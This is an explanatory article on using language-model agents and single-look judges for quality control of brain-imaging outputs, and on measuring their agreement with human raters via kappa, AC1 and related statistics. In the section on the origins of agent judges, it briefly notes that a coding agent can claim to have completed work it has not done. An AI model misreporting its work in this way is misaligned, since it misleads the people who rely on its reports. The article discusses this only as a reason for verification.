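# Language-model agents as quality-control judges: how they compare with single-look judges and human raters

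## What is an agent judge, and what does quality control ask of it?

Quality control means deciding, case by case, whether an output is good enough to use. In brain imaging, this decision comes up after almost every processing step, such as skull stripping, a typical example. An MRI scan of the head shows the skull, scalp and eyes as well as the brain. Most analyses use only the brain, so a program draws a boundary around it (the mask) and deletes everything outside. The program nearly always returns a mask, but sometimes the mask still includes scalp or dura, the tough membrane under the skull, and sometimes it leaves out part of the brain's surface. Someone has to decide whether the mask is accurate enough, because later steps use it without correcting it, whether they measure the thickness of the cortex or train a classifier to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

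People have usually made this decision, with a computed number or two to help. Researchers now also give it to AI models, including some that can zoom in on the picture and check again before answering. A rater is a person who makes the decision, and a judge is a model or system that does.

### Three ways to check one scan

The easiest way to check an output is to measure it. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system of AI models that runs a brain-imaging study from raw scans to finished predictions. After skull stripping, NEXUS computes the volume inside the mask in millilitres and flags scans whose volume is unusual for the group. *NeuroPilot* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts holes in the mask and measures how much it differs from one that a separate program draws for the same head. Its automated check of this step takes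 12.2 seconds per person. A language model runs the measurements and proposes repairs, while people look at the pictures and make the final decision.

A single number, such as a brain mask's volume, doesn't show where the mask is wrong. If a mask includes 20 millilitres of scalp on one side and cuts off 20 millilitres of cortex on the other, the errors cancel and the volume is ordinary. A flawless mask can also have a volume that stands out from the group if the person has an unusually small brain.

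A rater can see where the mask went wrong by looking at the picture, but this is slow. For skull stripping, Chen and colleagues report 17 minutes of inspection per scan, plus another 17 of tuning to fix errors. Manual work across all five checks in their pipeline takes 177 minutes per person, against 25.4 seconds for automated screening, which they report as a 418-fold speed-up. This somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because 79 of the 177 minutes are spent on tuning, which the 25.4 seconds don't include. For inspection alone, the speed-up is about 230-fold, and a person still has to review scans that the software marks WARN.

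Raters also miss problems. A head scan has well over a hundred slices in each direction, and nobody studies every one with equal care. When Chen and colleagues compared the software's verdicts with one expert's on 50 scans, the software had failed some that the expert had passed. Three other experts reviewed those scans and agreed with the software. The review covered only disagreements of this kind, so it shows that experts make mistakes but not how often.

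The remaining option is to show the picture to a model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, and it can follow written instructions and answer questions. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. To check skull stripping, NEXUS arranges nine slices from three viewing directions in a grid and draws the edge of the mask as a red line. It gives this grid to a vision-language model, along with written criteria and a few examples of good and bad cuts. The model returns ACCEPTABLE or REJECTED, with a short reason for a rejection. A complete NEXUS run on 160 scans from an Alzheimer's study cost only $6.46 in model fees on average, including all the planning and programming.

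The weakness is that the picture can omit or shrink faults. A fault between the nine slices does not appear in the grid, and a sliver of missing cortex may cover only a few pixels of one tile.

### One look, or a look followed by checks

A model can use tools before it answers. A tool is a program that the model requests by writing a command in an agreed format. Software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a model that does this in a loop, with each result available before the next request.

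You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the difference between the two kinds of judge into symbols. (Their survey first came out in January 2026; the definitions below date from the November revision.) A single-look judge is a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is everything supplied with it, such as criteria, examples or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. For the stripped scan, x is the nine-slice grid and C is the criteria plus the example pictures. The model receives both once and answers. The formula stays the same even if the model reasons at length before answering, because it receives no new evidence while reasoning.

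An agent judge needs four lines:

- aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). The state s holds the case and all findings so far. Given that state, the judge's policy π selects an action a.
- oₜ = Ω(aₜ). Carrying out the action returns an observation o.
- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). An update u adds the observation to the state.
- ŷ = g(s_T). When checking ends, at step T, the verdict follows from the final state.

For the same scan, an agent judge's starting state is the same grid, criteria and examples. Suppose the red line seems to run slightly inside the brain near the top of one side view. The first action is a few lines of code that crop and enlarge that corner. The observation is the enlarged crop, which shows the line cutting through the folds of the cortex, and the state now includes that finding. Because one slice can mislead, the next action enlarges the matching region in a front view, where the line also cuts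 through cortex. The judge stops and returns REJECTED, with missing cortex as the reason. If the first crop had shown the line following the brain's surface, the judge could have checked another doubtful spot or passed the scan. NEXUS works roughly this way, letting its vision-language model crop and zoom over several turns before it gives a verdict.

Zooming is a rather weak example of what the survey describes, though. You and colleagues argue for agent judges because x and C may lack a fact on which the verdict depends, such as whether a piece of code runs. Every pixel in an enlarged crop was already in the grid. If zooming helps, it is because the model uses fine detail better when that detail fills the frame. An agent judge that can only crop the grid has no more chance than a single-look judge of catching a fault between slices. To catch one, it would need a tool that opens the scan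 itself and draws new slices.

The survey's definition is looser than the word "agent" suggests, because the policy π can be a fixed script and the number of steps can be fixed too. A judge that always enlarges the same four regions and then decides still qualifies. The definition does require at least one explicit check whose result is used in the verdict. Asking a model ten times about the same grid and taking the majority does not count, since all ten votes rest on the same x and C. Having the model answer once as a radiologist and once as a physicist does not count either if each persona merely gives its own overall score. The definition also excludes judges that plan checks but never carry them out, and those that display intermediate findings which no later step uses.

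Their scope also includes some judges without tools, such as groups of models that read one another's criticisms and then reconsider. For inspecting images, it is more useful to define an agent judge narrowly, as one that runs checks with tools and uses the results to reach its verdict.

### From code to images

The name comes from software development, where *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) set out to grade agents that write programs. It extended "LLM-as-a-judge", the existing practice of having one large language model grade another's output, by giving the judge the means to investigate. The test set has 55 development tasks with 365 separate requirements in total. One task is to write a script that hides the word "FUTURE" in images and saves them at 1080p resolution in a particular folder. A coding agent can report that it has done all this when it has not, so the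 judge needs to open the folder to check. Three human experts spent 86.5 hours judging the work of three coding systems, including the time they spent settling disagreements through debate. Zhuge and colleagues hoped to avoid that work by using an agent judge.

Zhuge and colleagues' judge maps a project's files, finds the one a requirement refers to, and reads it, whether it holds code, text, an image or a video. It can also retrieve relevant passages from the log of what the coding agent did. Then it decides whether the work meets the requirement. They also built modules for planning, memory and code search, but the best-performing version left them out. Planning was unstable, and one wrong verdict in memory could lead to a chain of others. Without a module for planning its next step, the system that gave the field its name is closer to a set routine than to a free investigation.

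Agent judges began working with images gradually. In the January version of their survey, You and colleagues list CodeVisionary, a judge of generated code that takes screenshots as well as running unit tests, and ARM-Thinker, a judge of multimodal answers that crops and zooms. For the November revision, they tallied the tools in 34 judges by hand and counted 60 uses, of which 17 were code execution, 13 were web search, and three were image operations such as crop and zoom. The tally does not cover the whole literature, but it suggests that agent judges still rarely use such tools to re-examine an image.

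Checks are also less conclusive for images than for code. An agent can find out whether a program runs by running it. When it enlarges part of an image, the same model that may have misread the grid still has to read the crop. Success at judging code is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would judge brain scans.

### What a good verdict could mean

A claim that a judge works can mean that it agrees with people, that it finds the faults, or that its verdicts improve the steps that follow. Testing each of these requires a different experiment.

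To measure agreement, researchers give the same outputs to the judge and to human raters and compare their verdicts. Han and colleagues did this with three raters at several checkpoints, the pipeline stages where someone inspects the outputs, and reported a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. Chen and colleagues report 80 to 90 percent agreement with their one expert. Such data are fairly easy to collect, but the comparison treats the human verdict as the standard. On some of Chen and colleagues' scans, the software was right and three further experts overruled the first, but the agreement figure still counts those scans against the software. The measure also counts a judge as correct when it misses the same problems as its raters.

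Two rates measure how well a judge finds faults. Its detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that it fails, and its false-fail rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. Calculating either requires knowing which outputs are faulty, and one way to know is to add the faults deliberately. Chen and colleagues took scans of 500 people from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study, put one fault each into 400 and left 100 intact. For skull stripping, they deleted bits of brain from the mask, let it leak into dura or scalp, or trimmed it too tightly. A mild leak added 2 percent of dura, and a severe one added 10 percent of scalp. The software flagged 87.8 percent of the mild faults at this step, 98.5 percent of the severe ones and none of the intact scans. These are good results for the injected faults, but the researchers chose those faults, and their design pairs each with a measurement suited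 to catching it. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the software would catch other kinds of failure.

The effect on later work is the hardest of these to measure. Han and colleagues trained models to predict diagnoses, once with the scans that quality control had rejected and once without them. Including the rejected scans made predictions clearly worse on ADHD-200, a set of functional scans from people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and slightly worse on ADNI. This supports quality control as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of judging processed images, because the filter also covers the raw scans. In the one ADHD-200 run that they describe step by step, 24 people were excluded at the raw-scan check and one after preprocessing.

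Chen and colleagues found that people whose scans the software flagged at skull stripping had a thinner cortex, by 0.39 standard deviations on average. They take differences of this kind as proof that the flags pick out corrupted measurements, which may be partly true. But Alzheimer's disease also thins the cortex, and ADNI includes patients with the disease, so the flagged group may simply have been sicker.

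The same gap exists outside medicine, where developers use judges to choose among a model's answers or to supply the reward signal in training. According to You and colleagues, high scores on the standard tests of judges may not predict any gain in either use.

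## How is agreement measured, and what does correcting for chance do?

Chen and colleagues' figure of 80 to 90 percent is observed agreement, the share of cases on which two raters or judges give the same verdict. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side passes an output. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 brain masks and choose the ten to fail at random. On average, they both pass 81 masks and both fail one, so they agree on 82 percent without looking at any masks. If each failed half the masks at random, they would agree on only 50 percent on average.

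Chance-corrected coefficients rescale observed agreement to allow for this. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, the two that come up most in studies of model judges, have the same form:

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa and AC1 both correct for chance with the formula (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is an estimate of how much agreement guessing would produce. The numerator is the agreement gained over chance, and the denominator is the most that could be gained. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative score. The two measures differ only in how they estimate Pe, but their estimates can be very far apart when nearly all verdicts are passes.

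### A worked example

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that have to act on pictures, for instance by turning a photo of an event poster into a calendar entry. A language model plays the user, but it sometimes plays the part badly, dropping a request or never sending a picture, so another model (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) reviews each conversation and passes or fails the simulated user. This report calls this kind of judge a single-look judge. To check the judge, one human annotator rated 100 of the conversations without seeing its verdicts.

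| | Judge: PASS | Judge: FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: PASS | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Annotator: FAIL | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

They agreed on 73 passes and 4 fails, so Po = 0.77.

For kappa, the chance term comes from multiplying the two sides' own rates. The annotator passed 90 percent and the judge 79 percent. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a conversation with probability 0.90 × 0.79 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.21:

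- Pe = 0.711 + 0.021 = 0.732
- kappa = (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) = 0.038 / 0.268 = 0.14

In conversations rather than proportions, chance would produce about 73 agreements and the judge managed 77, out of a possible 100.

For AC1 with two verdicts, the chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two sides' rates for one of the verdicts. Using passes or fails gives the same result. Here p is (0.90 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.845:

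- Pe = 2 × 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.262
- AC1 = (0.77 − 0.262) / (1 − 0.262) = 0.508 / 0.738 = 0.69

The same hundred pairs of verdicts give 0.14 or 0.69, depending on the coefficient. The table is less ambiguous. It gives a detection rate of 4 out of 10 and a false-fail rate of 17 out of 90, or 19 percent. A judge that failed 21 conversations at random would catch about two of the ten bad ones. If Ma and colleagues used this judge to discard spoiled conversations, 17 of every 21 it removed would be fine by the annotator's standard.

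The rarity of failures, to which Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa, is only part of the explanation. If the judge had caught nine of the ten failures, with everything else in the table the same, failures would be just as rare but kappa would be 0.42. AC1 would rise only from 0.69 to 0.74. AC1 therefore barely distinguishes a judge that misses most failures from one that catches nearly all of them, which is a drawback in a measure of quality control.

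Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases. If two raters pass an output and one fails it, one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of passes among all the raters' verdicts combined. Ma and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa in a separate exercise, in which three experts judged whether the assistants themselves had done their tasks. Pairs of experts agreed on 89 percent of cases on average. The majority passed 44 percent, which puts chance agreement at about 0.51, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.78.

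### The judge that passes everything

A judge that passed all 100 conversations would agree with the annotator 90 times, more often than the real judge did. Its kappa would be zero because, with pass rates of 0.90 and 1, the agreement expected by chance is also 0.90, and kappa subtracts that from the observed agreement. Its AC1 would be 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the real judge, so by that measure the real judge does worse than passing every conversation without review.

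This always-pass baseline is easy to work out for any rater. Say the rater passes a share q of outputs. The imaginary judge passes all of them, so the two agree whenever the rater passes, and Po = q. The average pass rate is p = (1 + q)/2, and 1 − p is (1 − q)/2. AC1's chance term is therefore

2 × (1 + q)/2 × (1 − q)/2 = (1 − q²)/2

Putting this into the common form and multiplying top and bottom by 2 gives

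AC1 = (q² + 2q − 1) / (q² + 1)

A judge that passes every output gets an AC1 of 0.20 when the rater passes half of them. Its AC1 rises to 0.60 when the rater passes 70 percent, 0.76 at 80 percent and 0.95 at 95 percent. Kappa for the same judge is zero unless the rater also passes everything, in which case kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Most pipelines produce mostly good outputs, so an AC1 of 0.8 or 0.9 means little without the rater's pass rate.

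### Is low kappa a fault in kappa?

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two ways in which kappa behaves oddly. The first is that kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high, if one verdict is much more common than the other. The second is that kappa can be higher when one rater is consistently harsher than the other, which seems perverse. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 cases, 70 passes and 10 fails. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, both raters pass 80 cases and kappa is 0.38. If the same rater is stricter in all 20, the pass rates are 90 and 70 percent and kappa rises to 0.41.

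AC1 was a response to the drop in kappa when agreement is high. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes for 118 people and they disagree on the other seven, so they agree 94 percent of the time. Yet kappa is −0.02 and a close relative of kappa is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers it obvious that these raters agree well. I would be less sure of that if "no" were the verdict that mattered, because one rater said no twice and the other five times, but never about the same person.

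Gwet's mathematical argument is stronger than the example. Suppose two raters each judge 90 percent of good outputs and 90 percent of faulty outputs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82 percent of outputs however common faults are. But their kappa, by Gwet's formulas, falls from 0.64 when half the outputs are faulty to 0.39 when a tenth are and 0.07 when one in a hundred is, even though their skill is the same. Kappa therefore can't be compared between a checkpoint with many failures and one with few.

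Still, FAIL verdicts do become less reliable as faults become rarer. When one output in a hundred is faulty, each of these raters gives a FAIL verdict to about eleven in a hundred, nearly all of them wrongly, and the other rater confirms only one in six of those verdicts. Unlike observed agreement, kappa reflects this problem, which matters to anyone who has to act on a FAIL verdict.

The formula for AC1 comes from a model of guessing. Gwet assumes that a rater knows the right verdict for some cases and flips a coin for the rest. Agreement is due to chance when the raters agree and at least one of them flipped a coin. When either rater flips a coin, the probability of agreeing is one half, so the chance term is half the share of cases with a coin flip. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of passes.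 The estimate is 1 when passes and fails are equally common and 0 when every verdict is the same. The chance term is half of this, or 2p(1 − p).

The weak point is the estimate of how often raters guess, which treats lopsided verdicts as a sign of certainty. That may be reasonable for a careful expert looking at mostly good masks, but a judge that always passes masks also gives lopsided verdicts. The model doesn't account for such a judge, which passes masks out of habit and is neither certain nor guessing at random.

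*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p). If two raters each pass a share p of outputs independently, this is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. For a fixed level of observed agreement, more lopsided verdicts lower kappa and raise AC1. In one of the paper's examples, applied here to masks, two raters each fail ten masks out of a hundred but never the same one, which is the worst agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

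Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa, meaning closer on average to the true reliability. Vach and Gerke reply that this comparison takes its "true" value from the same guessing model used to derive AC1, so the result is unsurprising. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful in its own right, with its own scale of interpretation.

AC1 also depends on prevalence, which people criticize in kappa. For the two raters who are right 90 percent of the time, AC1 is 0.64 when half of the outputs have faults, 0.74 when a tenth do, and 0.78 when a hundredth do. Kappa changes more than AC1 and falls as faults become rarer.

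Researchers who test model judges are still divided over which agreement coefficient to use. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) uses AC1 as its main measure of how well language models and people agree on which documents answer a search query. Relevant documents are scarce, and in groups where nearly all documents had the same label, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied. Some of the variation in AC1, however, must come from how uneven the labels are in each group. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting at least one other, because the coefficients measure different things.

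Much of the dispute is about how much credit two raters deserve for passing the same output. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty have agreed on something important, provided that both really checked. One may be willing to assume this of trained engineers, but it is an open question for a model judge. Answering it requires looking at how the judge rates outputs that should fail. Kappa is the better guide for that purpose because it gives no credit for passing everything, but a kappa value applies only to the sample it was calculated from and that sample's failure rate.

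### Does kappa need two fixed raters?

Caban (2026) raises a broader objection in *Measurement Without Validity*. Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two raters score every item. Caban argues that evaluations of AI agents almost never meet this condition because developers rotate judge models, crowdsourced annotators come and go, and an agent judge has no fixed identity as a rater, since it assembles its verdict from several interacting modules. On this view, kappa gives a mathematically invalid result for such evaluations.

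Kappa's chance correction also works for a judge made of several modules, because it needs only the rate at which each rater gives each verdict. How the judge reaches its verdict, whether with one model call or thirty crops of an image, does not enter the calculation. If the same model with the same prompt and tools judges every case, it counts as one rater. Randomness between runs is a reasonable worry, but researchers can measure it. Ma and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same conversations for two of the assistants, and the success rates had standard deviations of less than one percentage point. Individual verdicts could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out, so comparing the runs case by case is a better check.

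Rotating annotators can inflate kappa when lenient annotators are paired with lenient judges and strict with strict. For example, suppose two batches contain equally good outputs. In one, a lenient annotator and a lenient judge each pass 90 percent at random, and in the other, a stricter pair each pass 50 percent at random. Kappa is zero within each batch. When the batches are pooled, annotators and judges each pass 70 percent overall, observed agreement is 0.66, chance agreement is 0.58, and kappa is 0.19. The apparent agreement comes entirely from the pairing. Assigning annotators to cases at random, independently of the judge, prevents this, and so does computing kappa separately for each pair.

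Caban recommends Cohen's kappa when two fixed raters put every item into categories, and elsewhere treats kappa between an automated grader and a human reference as the standard, if imperfect, way to validate the grader. Ma and colleagues' table fits that description. The recommended alternatives also give similar values on that table. Fleiss' kappa is 0.12 and Krippendorff's alpha, a more general coefficient that allows for missing ratings, is 0.13, compared with 0.14 for Cohen's kappa.

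Using a fixed pair of raters limits how far the result generalizes. A kappa against one annotator describes agreement with that annotator, and another might be stricter. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the choice of raters adds its own uncertainty, which earlier variance formulas ignored because they accounted only for the choice of cases.

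Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban also puts the share with a mismatched, incomplete or absent statistic at about 80 percent, but that figure is less certain because the results from the four coders, one human and three language models, ranged from 61 to 84 percent. The papers were hand-picked to cover known problems, so neither number is an estimate for the whole field.

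### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The words nearly always come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

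Landis and Koch set these boundaries to keep their wording consistent in one example, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43 percent of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, and kappa is 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

The labels don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. A kappa of 0.65 might be fine for sorting holiday photos but unacceptable for checking scans before a drug trial. The labels also don't show that kappa depends on the failure rate: the two raters who are right 90 percent of the time would be "substantial" on one sample and "slight" on another. Caban rejects the scale for model judges and proposes minimum values of 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80 for Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the consequences of a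 mistake. Tying the threshold to the consequences is sensible, but the specific numbers are still conventions.

Applying the labels to AC1 is worse, and Vach and Gerke say researchers should not do it. By the formula above, a judge that passes everything reaches "substantial" agreement with the rater once the rater passes about 71 percent of outputs, and "almost perfect" agreement at about 84 percent.

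### What to report together

Even when kappa measures agreement well, it doesn't distinguish false passes (failed tasks judged complete) from false alarms (completed tasks judged failed). Ma and colleagues compared several models at judging whether the assistants had completed their tasks, using the majority verdict of the three experts on 100 conversations as the reference. An open-weight model, Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, had a slightly higher kappa than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but it passed ten of the 56 tasks the experts had judged failed, while Claude passed two. Ma and colleagues preferred Claude because they wanted few false passes. Someone more concerned about false alarms could reasonably have chosen Qwen.

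| What the judge assessed | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Always-pass AC1 | Detection rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users (Claude) | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 4 of 10 | 17 of 90 |
| Assistants (Claude) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 54 of 56 | 12 of 44 |
| Assistants (Qwen) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 46 of 56 | 3 of 44 |

Claude's AC1 is about the same for judging simulated users as for judging assistants, but the baselines and detection rates show that the two results differ. Most of the assistants' outputs fail, so the harder baseline to beat is a judge that fails everything, which scores 0.33.

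A low kappa can mislead in the other direction. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick out studies for a literature review from their titles and abstracts. Human screeners had included only 34 of 8,277 studies. The model found 31 of them and wrongly kept about 1,120 others. Its kappa was 0.045, which looks very poor, yet using the model would cut the reading from 8,277 abstracts to about 1,150 and miss only three studies. Its AC1 was 0.84, which Yamoah and colleagues call strong, but a model that excluded every study would have scored 0.996. The counts are helpful in deciding whether to use this model, but neither coefficient is much help.

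A study of a judge should therefore report the full two-by-two table, along with kappa, AC1, the detection and false-fail rates, and the always-pass baseline. The table matters most, because readers can compute everything else from it. It also shows how few failures a result may rest on, and rates based on so few need confidence intervals. Ma and colleagues' sample had only ten bad conversations, so catching one more would have raised the detection rate from 40 to 50 percent.

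## How far do human raters agree with one another?

To tell whether a judge such as Ma and colleagues' agrees closely enough with its annotator, we need to know how closely a second annotator would agree with the first. Brain-imaging researchers have measured agreement between human raters many times, and kappa between two experts can be 0.4 on one task and above 0.8 on another.

### How much raters agree

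Scans of fetal brains are often poor because the fetus moves. In *FetMRQC* (Sanchez, Esteban and colleagues, 2023), two trained raters, a physician with five years' experience and an engineer with 20, scored the same 211 stacks, each a set of parallel slices through a fetal brain. The scale ran from 0 to 4, and a score below 1 meant exclusion. Their ratings correlated at 0.75, and kappa for the decision to include or exclude was 0.58. About a third of the project's stacks fell below the cut-off, so a shortage of failures does not explain why kappa wasn't higher.

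One imaging laboratory tested its raters on three tasks, all with pass or fail verdicts. Two experts, with more than 30 and more than 10 years' experience, first rated 338 raw scans, with a kappa of only 0.40. The laboratory then picked 99 of these: 33 that both experts had passed, 33 that both had failed and 33 on which they had disagreed. Nine trainees studied written criteria and example videos, then rated the 99 scans. Fleiss' kappa for the trainees and the senior expert's final verdicts was 0.44.

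The second task was registration, in which a program lines up each brain with a standard template. Eight trainees and the senior expert rated 99 images, again with a third of them borderline, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. For skull segmentation, in which a program labels the bone of the skull, the two experts rated 1,746 outputs and reached a kappa of 0.83. The two lower figures come from samples that the laboratory deliberately made difficult. Those figures also mostly reflect agreement among the trainees, because few rater pairs included the expert.

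Experts don't necessarily do better at registration. Benhajali, Badhwar and colleagues (2020), in *A Standardized Protocol for Efficient and Reliable Quality Control of Brain Registration*, asked nine of them to label 100 images OK, Maybe or Fail, after a tutorial and 15 practice images. They used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring labels. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across pairs of experts, with a mean of 0.54. The same paper collects earlier results on visual quality control of brain scans:

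| Images | Raters | Labels | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2 | Include, exclude | Intraclass correlation 0.93 |
| 100 | 2 | Exclude, doubtful, accept | Cohen's kappa 0.39 |
| 100 in each of two phases | 2, then 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Observed agreement 100%, then 85% |
| 80 | 5 | Excellent, good, doubtful, failed | "Reliability" 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1, rating twice | Accept, fail | Dice coefficient 0.96 |

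These figures are not on the same scale. An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the images. The Dice coefficient is the number of images that get a label both times, divided by the average number that get it each time. It isn't corrected for chance, so it is high for any label that raters nearly always use. The 0.96 also comes from one expert labeling the same images twice, so it doesn't measure agreement between different raters.

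### What raises or lowers agreement

Benhajali and colleagues conclude from their table that raters agree better with two labels than with three or more. The table is weak evidence for this because its two-label results use different agreement coefficients from the rest. *MRIQC* (Esteban, Birman and colleagues, 2017), the source of the 0.39, provides a better test. Two experts watched a 20-second animation of each scan, then chose exclude, doubtful or accept. When the researchers merged "doubtful" with "accept" in the existing ratings, kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.51.

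Much of the disagreement involves the middle label, Maybe. Among Benhajali and colleagues' experts, the Dice coefficient averaged 0.80 for Fail and never fell below 0.67, while for Maybe it was as low as 0.23 in one pair. Joshi, G and colleagues (2026), in *Development of reference Image Quality Metrics for quantitative MRI research using MRIQC*, compared six raters from two groups on 100 scans. All six chose the same label for only 21 scans, of which 19 were OK, two were Fail and none was Maybe. Unanimity among six people is hard to reach, but the lack of any unanimous Maybe fits the other results.

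A study can avoid this problem by not offering raters a middle label. In *Reproducible Brain Charts* (Shafiei, Esper and colleagues, 2025), raters passed or failed four slices from each scan, and a scan was labeled "Artifact" if they disagreed about it. In a reliability test with six expert raters and 7,584 slices, mean kappa was 0.71.

Agreement is also higher when faults are easy to see. In the skull-segmentation task, each picture included a 3D rendering of the skull that made holes easy to spot, and the experts needed less than five seconds per output on average. Two experts also reached a kappa of 0.83 on 600 outlines of the cerebellum in *Population-wide cerebellar growth models of children and adolescents*. Outlines in that study were typically rejected because the cerebellum was partly outside the scan or the outline had large errors. Only about 5 percent of the study's 8,787 outlines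 were unusable, so kappa can be high even when failures are rare, if raters identify the same ones.

Sanchez and colleagues' raters agreed less about two subtler faults, fetal motion and uneven brightness, than about overall quality. One rater's scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other's for overall quality, but only 15 percent for motion and 2 percent for brightness. The raters had no training in grading these faults and often skipped them when a stack was clearly good or clearly bad, so the low figures partly reflect careless recording.

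The display also affects what a rater can see. The laboratory's senior expert rated the 99 raw scans twice as grids of slices and gave the same verdict both times on 91 of them (kappa 0.81). The expert later used a viewer that scrolls through the whole scan, and these verdicts matched the earlier final ones on 74 of 90 scans (kappa 0.57). A judge given a grid may therefore disagree with a rater who scrolled through the scan simply because the displays differed.

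In *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment*, Provins, Savary and colleagues (2025) had four raters score the quality of scans of 185 people on a scale of 1 to 4, with and without the face, which researchers often delete to protect privacy. Deleting the face also deletes traces that eye movement leaves in the background in front of it. Ratings rose by at most 0.12 points on average without the face, but a rater's two scores for a single scan could differ by about 0.9 points in either direction. Ordinary inconsistency accounts for some of that difference.

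Written criteria can change verdicts a great deal. Benhajali and colleagues drew bands about 8 millimetres wide around the brain's outline and over other landmarks, and raters tagged each place where the brain fell outside its band. Under the decision rule, an image with no tags is OK, one with isolated tags is Maybe, and one with two overlapping tags is Fail. The majority verdict of a group of volunteers agreed with one expert at a kappa of 0.34 before the protocol included this rule and a set of practice images, and at 0.61 with both in place. Benhajali and colleagues treat the improvement as preliminary because the earlier test used only 29 images.

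The laboratory saw a larger effect when its trainees started on 10,196 registrations. They were flagging 40 percent as failed or doubtful, while the experts expected the program to fail on 1 to 5 percent. The experts stopped the work, wrote an explicit rule and had the trainees start again. Nearly a quarter of the images already inspected received a different label, and the trainees passed 94 percent of the full set.

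Training doesn't always make raters agree. The raters in Provins and colleagues' study read a published protocol, attended a three-hour session and discussed their scores on 20 practice images. Their intraclass correlation was still only 0.54, and one rater remained much more lenient than the other three. That rater scored most of the 450 images in a single sitting, so fatigue may have contributed.

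### Different thresholds or different perceptions?

Two raters can disagree because they see different faults or because they tolerate the same fault differently. The laboratory's trainees often differed in tolerance. They could comment on each raw scan, and those who passed a scan often noted the same artifacts as those who failed it. Some explained that they had passed scans with mild faults because they expected later processing to correct them.

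Raters can disagree substantially because they apply different thresholds, as in this example from outside image rating. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed studies of programs that build brain images from incomplete scanner data. For 18 of the studies, three reviewers each made 126 judgements of whether a possible weakness was of Low, Unclear or High concern. One reviewer chose Low 33 percent of the time and another 62 percent. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.39, and Mai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to "a difference of threshold rather than of reading".

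Suppose they are right, and these two reviewers would have ranked all 126 judgements in the same order. The stricter reviewer's 42 Lows would all be among the other's 78, leaving 36 disagreements. Kappa for Low against everything else would then be 0.47, the highest possible for two reviewers with those rates. A difference in threshold alone can therefore produce a mediocre kappa. But the rates don't prove that the reviewers read the studies alike, since they could have chosen Low for different items.

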